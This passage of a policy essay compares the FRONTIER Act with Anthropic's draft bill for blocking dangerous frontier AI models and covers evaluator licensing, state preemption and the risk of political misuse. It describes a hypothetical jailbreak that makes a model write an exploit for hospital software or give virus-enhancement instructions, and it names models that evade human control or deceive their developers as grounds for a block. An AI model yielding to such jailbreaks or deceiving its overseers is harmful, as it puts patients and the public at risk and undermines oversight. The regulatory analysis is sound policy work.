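Several measures that officials and journalists cited as responses to the cutoff predated it. The European Commission proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package on June 3. The package aims to attract about €422 billion of investment in chips, data centers, cloud computing, AI and open-source software over ten years, and to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. Canada published a national AI strategy with similar aims in the week before the directive.

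The European package may not change much. The Commission has not said exactly where the money will come from, and only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and thought the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

On June 30 Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security. In July the Commission adopted an action plan on cybersecurity and AI meant to improve Europe's ability to evaluate models and secure dependable access to them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. These steps may help the allies test models and negotiate better, but they don't give them a model of their own.

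The German Marshall Fund also mentions that the domestic intelligence agencies of France and Germany replaced the American data company Palantir with European alternatives. This reduces their dependence, but Palantir is not a frontier developer, and it isn't clear that the cutoff influenced either decision.

No ally had an easy substitute for Anthropic's models. Mistral, the leading French developer, is behind its American competitors, and the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Britain, Canada and Australia. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford doubted that Europe should try to compete at all. She said smaller, more efficient models might be good enough if they were only a few percentage points worse.

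Wachter's suggestion is more practical for most users. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it whatever a foreign government decides, and UK AISI found that the best such models were only four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. But those models were Chinese, and a defender searching for a flaw that only Mythos can find would gain nothing from them. European law doesn't help here, because the AI Office can make a developer withdraw a model but can't make it supply one.

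## Should the power to block a model be written into law?

No American statute sets out when the government may take a frontier model off the market. When the Commerce Department did so in June 2026, it used export rules. Lawmakers now have two detailed proposals for a procedure: a bipartisan House bill and a draft from Anthropic. Both would let the government stop a model that threatened a catastrophe, but the House bill leaves the decision to the Secretary of Commerce and Anthropic's draft to a judge.

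### The House bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) is the leading frontier AI bill in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal think tank. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts joined him after learning how good Mythos was at hacking, and they introduced the bill on July 23, 2026.

In September, LegiScan still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

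The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and sets more requirements for bigger companies. Every developer of such a model must publish a report on its risks by the time it releases the model. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also keep an independent evaluator, who reports at least every six months. A new under secretary of commerce would license these evaluators.

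The under secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. This is a flaw, because developers may learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, and the law would then not cover those models.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. An evaluator who finds such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary could act without waiting for an evaluator.

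### Anthropic's draft and the state laws

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16, and the company confirmed that it was circulating the draft, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026). The draft's damage threshold is about the same as the House bill's. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the threshold came directly from California law, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

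The table draws on the text of the House bill and two accounts of Anthropic's draft, by Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* and 陈 (2026) in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, plus an outside evaluator for the largest companies | The developer, plus an outside evaluator |
| Are evaluators licensed? | Yes, by the Commerce Department | No, they certify themselves |
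| What triggers a block | A present or impending catastrophic risk | An imminent catastrophic risk from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| How a developer can object | A hearing before the secretary, then the courts once the order is final | In court, before any block |
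| What the public sees | Safety frameworks, edited audits and evaluations, final orders | Safety frameworks and transparency reports |
| State law | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Much the same, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have already passed laws on frontier AI. Anthropic supported all three, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes them as transparency legislation. They require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it noted that companies would face monetary penalties for breaking their published commitments and that the bill exempted smaller companies.

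The California and New York laws don't create a licensing system for evaluators or a procedure for blocking a model. A developer could therefore comply with them while selling a dangerous model, as long as it described the danger honestly and followed its own safety plan.

### A jailbreak on the third day

Suppose one of the largest developers releases a model on March 1. On March 4, a researcher finds a prompt that gets the model to write a working exploit for one brand of hospital booking software. The software flaw is already public, and the prompt doesn't bypass any of the model's other safeguards.

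Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would not have to report the jailbreak, because a jailbreak alone is not one of the incidents it must report within 72 hours. Those incidents are stolen or altered weights, loss of control, a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, and catastrophic harm.

But if the researcher told the Secretary of Commerce on March 4, the secretary could issue a provisional order the same day. He would need only a "preliminary determination" that the risk was imminent and catastrophic, which he could make without a technical assessment. He would have to let the developer respond and fix the problem first, unless he explained in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait.

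The developer would have until March 14 to ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the secretary or someone he appoints would run the hearing, and he could take 30 days to decide. No court could review the provisional order until he issued a final one, unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. If he did nothing more, the provisional order would lapse on April 18 at the latest. A final order would last 90 days, and he could renew it. A judge could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, and either side could appeal.

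The secretary should lose this case. An exploit for a known flaw in booking software is very unlikely to injure 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. The bill also excludes risks from information that the public can get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model).

That exclusion would not have covered Anthropic's main defense of Fable 5, which was that rival AI models could find the same flaws. Developers therefore could not use each other's weak safeguards as an excuse. But the bill also requires that a model's help with a weapon be "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from any model on sale is publicly available. Congress should settle that point before a court has to.

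Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who concluded on March 5 that the jailbreak posed an imminent risk would have 72 hours, until March 8, to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to make its own detailed case to a judge, who would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. The model would stay on sale in the meantime. Hashim and 陈 mention no deadline for the ruling, although Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency.

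An honest and competent official would leave the model alone under either design. The differences matter when the official is wrong or the danger is real. A single provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could easily have covered the 18 days of controls on Fable 5, without a judge's involvement. But the secretary would have had to state his reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, notify Congress within three days, and find materially different facts before issuing another provisional order. He could also have restricted only one use of the model, a milder remedy that officials lacked in June.

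If the jailbreak instead produced unpublished instructions for making a virus more contagious, people could keep collecting them under Anthropic's draft until a judge ruled, and no later order could retrieve them.

### Testing by qualified outsiders

In his June 10 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wants the government to require tests by qualified third parties for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. Officials could then block models that posed unacceptable risks.

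He did not always want this. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the important ones. He had seen this problem in Anthropic's voluntary rules, where a fixed list of requirements could lead the company to spend 95% of its effort on ones that hardly mattered. The hacking abilities of Mythos Preview convinced him that the risks were now clear enough for binding rules.

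The best reply is that testers of AI models know much less than testers of airplanes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized a similar blueprint from OpenAI for relying on evaluations and audits whose methods did not yet exist. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published with Amodei's essay, concedes that a mature independent evaluation industry doesn't exist either.

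This is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety. But if a model builds a working exploit in a test, it can build one, even if the testers' methods are crude. The FRONTIER Act also gives evaluators some time to develop, since the largest companies don't have to hire one until a year after the department licenses the first evaluator able to take on a client.

The quality of the evaluators may be a bigger problem. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects auditors under Anthropic's draft to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. Licensing would exclude the worst auditors, but under the FRONTIER Act each developer would still choose its own evaluator. In its June framework, Anthropic called this "evaluator shopping" and suggested assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Congress should add random assignment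 to the House bill.

### Voluntary cooperation

The Trump administration preferred a voluntary arrangement in its June order on testing. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that many Americans associate with long waits.

The argument against creating such an office is serious. Slow approvals could erase much of developers' lead, and the threat of a ban could make them less open with testers. Officials can also revise a voluntary framework quickly, while Congress may need years to amend a law.

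Kahn replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation. The FRONTIER Act would also be much less restrictive than Sacks's comparison suggests, since developers could release a model without waiting for approval.

A better reply is that the administration promised voluntary cooperation on June 2 and then forced two models off the market on June 12. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* asks readers to imagine a country with a large drug industry, no drug regulator, and officials who boast about the lack of licensing. Then a company announces a cancer cure that kills at a slightly higher dose. Officials would probably do something, and without a law they would have to improvise. Developers should therefore compare a written blocking power with an improvised one, because officials have already shown that they will block a model without specific legislation.

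### A license before release

Some safety advocates think both proposals intervene too late. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a stricter bill in September 2025. The bill would make developers of the most powerful systems submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

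The argument for writing this power into law is that some mistakes, such as releasing a dangerous open-weight model, are permanent. Delays and missing evidence keep a model off the market if the developer has to show that it is safe before release, but keep it on the market if the government has to prove danger afterward.

According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that Anthropic's draft requires the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available.

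The Commerce Department's small testing center isn't ready to run a strict licensing system, and a license from an overworked examiner could give false reassurance. Licensing would also make hospitals and utilities wait longer for models that could help them find their security flaws. A reasonable compromise would require approval only for models that show exceptional ability in a dangerous field, such as designing viruses. The threshold would have to be much more precise than a count of computing operations.

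Advocates also worry that Congress will block stronger state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an early version of Obernolte and Trahan's plan that would have overridden state laws for three years. The bill they introduced in July sets no end date for the override. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

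In exchange, state attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers for penalties. The bill also preserves laws that do not single out AI developers, so California could probably continue its public nuisance suit against OpenAI.

That would be a decent trade if federal officials could keep raising their standards. The FRONTIER Act would let them, because it requires the under secretary to review the requirements for safety frameworks every year. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so states would lose their power to improve the rules without any federal agency gaining it.

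### Did Anthropic write rules to suit itself?

Anthropic had several reasons to care about who could block its models. The Next Web noted in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that the company was fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its framework in June.

Chen argued that the October draft favored established companies because they could adapt to the rules most cheaply, while newcomers faced high costs to enter the market. This argument is not very convincing if the draft uses the thresholds in Anthropic's framework. Those cover only companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending, so a start-up would not have to comply until it was already large.

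Comparing the draft with the June framework gives better evidence. The framework called for standards for evaluators and suggested licensing them, but the draft lets them certify themselves. The framework opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong as the framework's toughest proposals. It listed court approval as one option for limiting officials' power, and added that officials might issue a provisional order in an emergency, which would be reversed after a set period if a court did not uphold it. In the draft, Anthropic kept court approval but left out the emergency power.

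Cimino replied that the draft was only a translation of some of the framework's ideas for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He said the company would revise the language on state law, and that the bar for blocking a model "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Hashim also says the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

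Nearly all of these omissions benefit developers, though any company's first draft will leave some things out. Fear of the government may explain them as well as greed does, since officials had shut down Anthropic's newest models in June. Whatever the motive, lawmakers should use the company's technical knowledge but write the enforcement provisions themselves.

### Could officials use the power to punish critics?

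The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which a federal judge found to be retaliation, is a strong example for people who distrust any government power over models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought politics also played a part in the June directive.

The danger would remain even if a secretary never issued a bad order. Suppose an official phones a developer the week before a major release and says he is worried about its safeguards and its chief executive's recent interviews. A judge would have nothing in writing to review. The developer, which could lose millions of dollars a day if the release were blocked, may cancel the next interview. A later Congress could also extend the power to misinformation, though people now propose it for biological weapons.

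Supporters of a statute can answer that officials were able to punish Anthropic without one. The FRONTIER Act would take away some of officials' power. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any attempt to do so another way. The secretary would have to publish final orders, so the public could compare how he treated different companies.

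This protection has a gap because it depends on the reason officials give. They could say they were restricting a model because a foreign company had access to it, and then use export controls as before. A judge could look past the stated reason, but only after a lawsuit.

陈 reports that Anthropic's draft bars other agencies from halting a model on their own, but Cimino says it does not replace export controls or other national security powers. If Cimino is right, the draft would not have prevented the June directive either.

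A 45-day order without ordinary court review gives an official too much power over a company whose product may be out of date within months, but waiting for a judge before acting is too slow for a biological threat. Mowshowitz, who criticized Anthropic's draft, wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterward, under a formal procedure that a developer could quickly challenge in court. He points out that workplace safety law, which Cimino had cited as an example to follow, lets officials get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer.

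Congress could combine the two proposals by letting the secretary stop a model immediately for about a week and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. An official who wanted to punish a critic would then have to defend his evidence in court within days. The rule would not have protected Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain designation, however, because that excluded a supplier rather than blocking a model.
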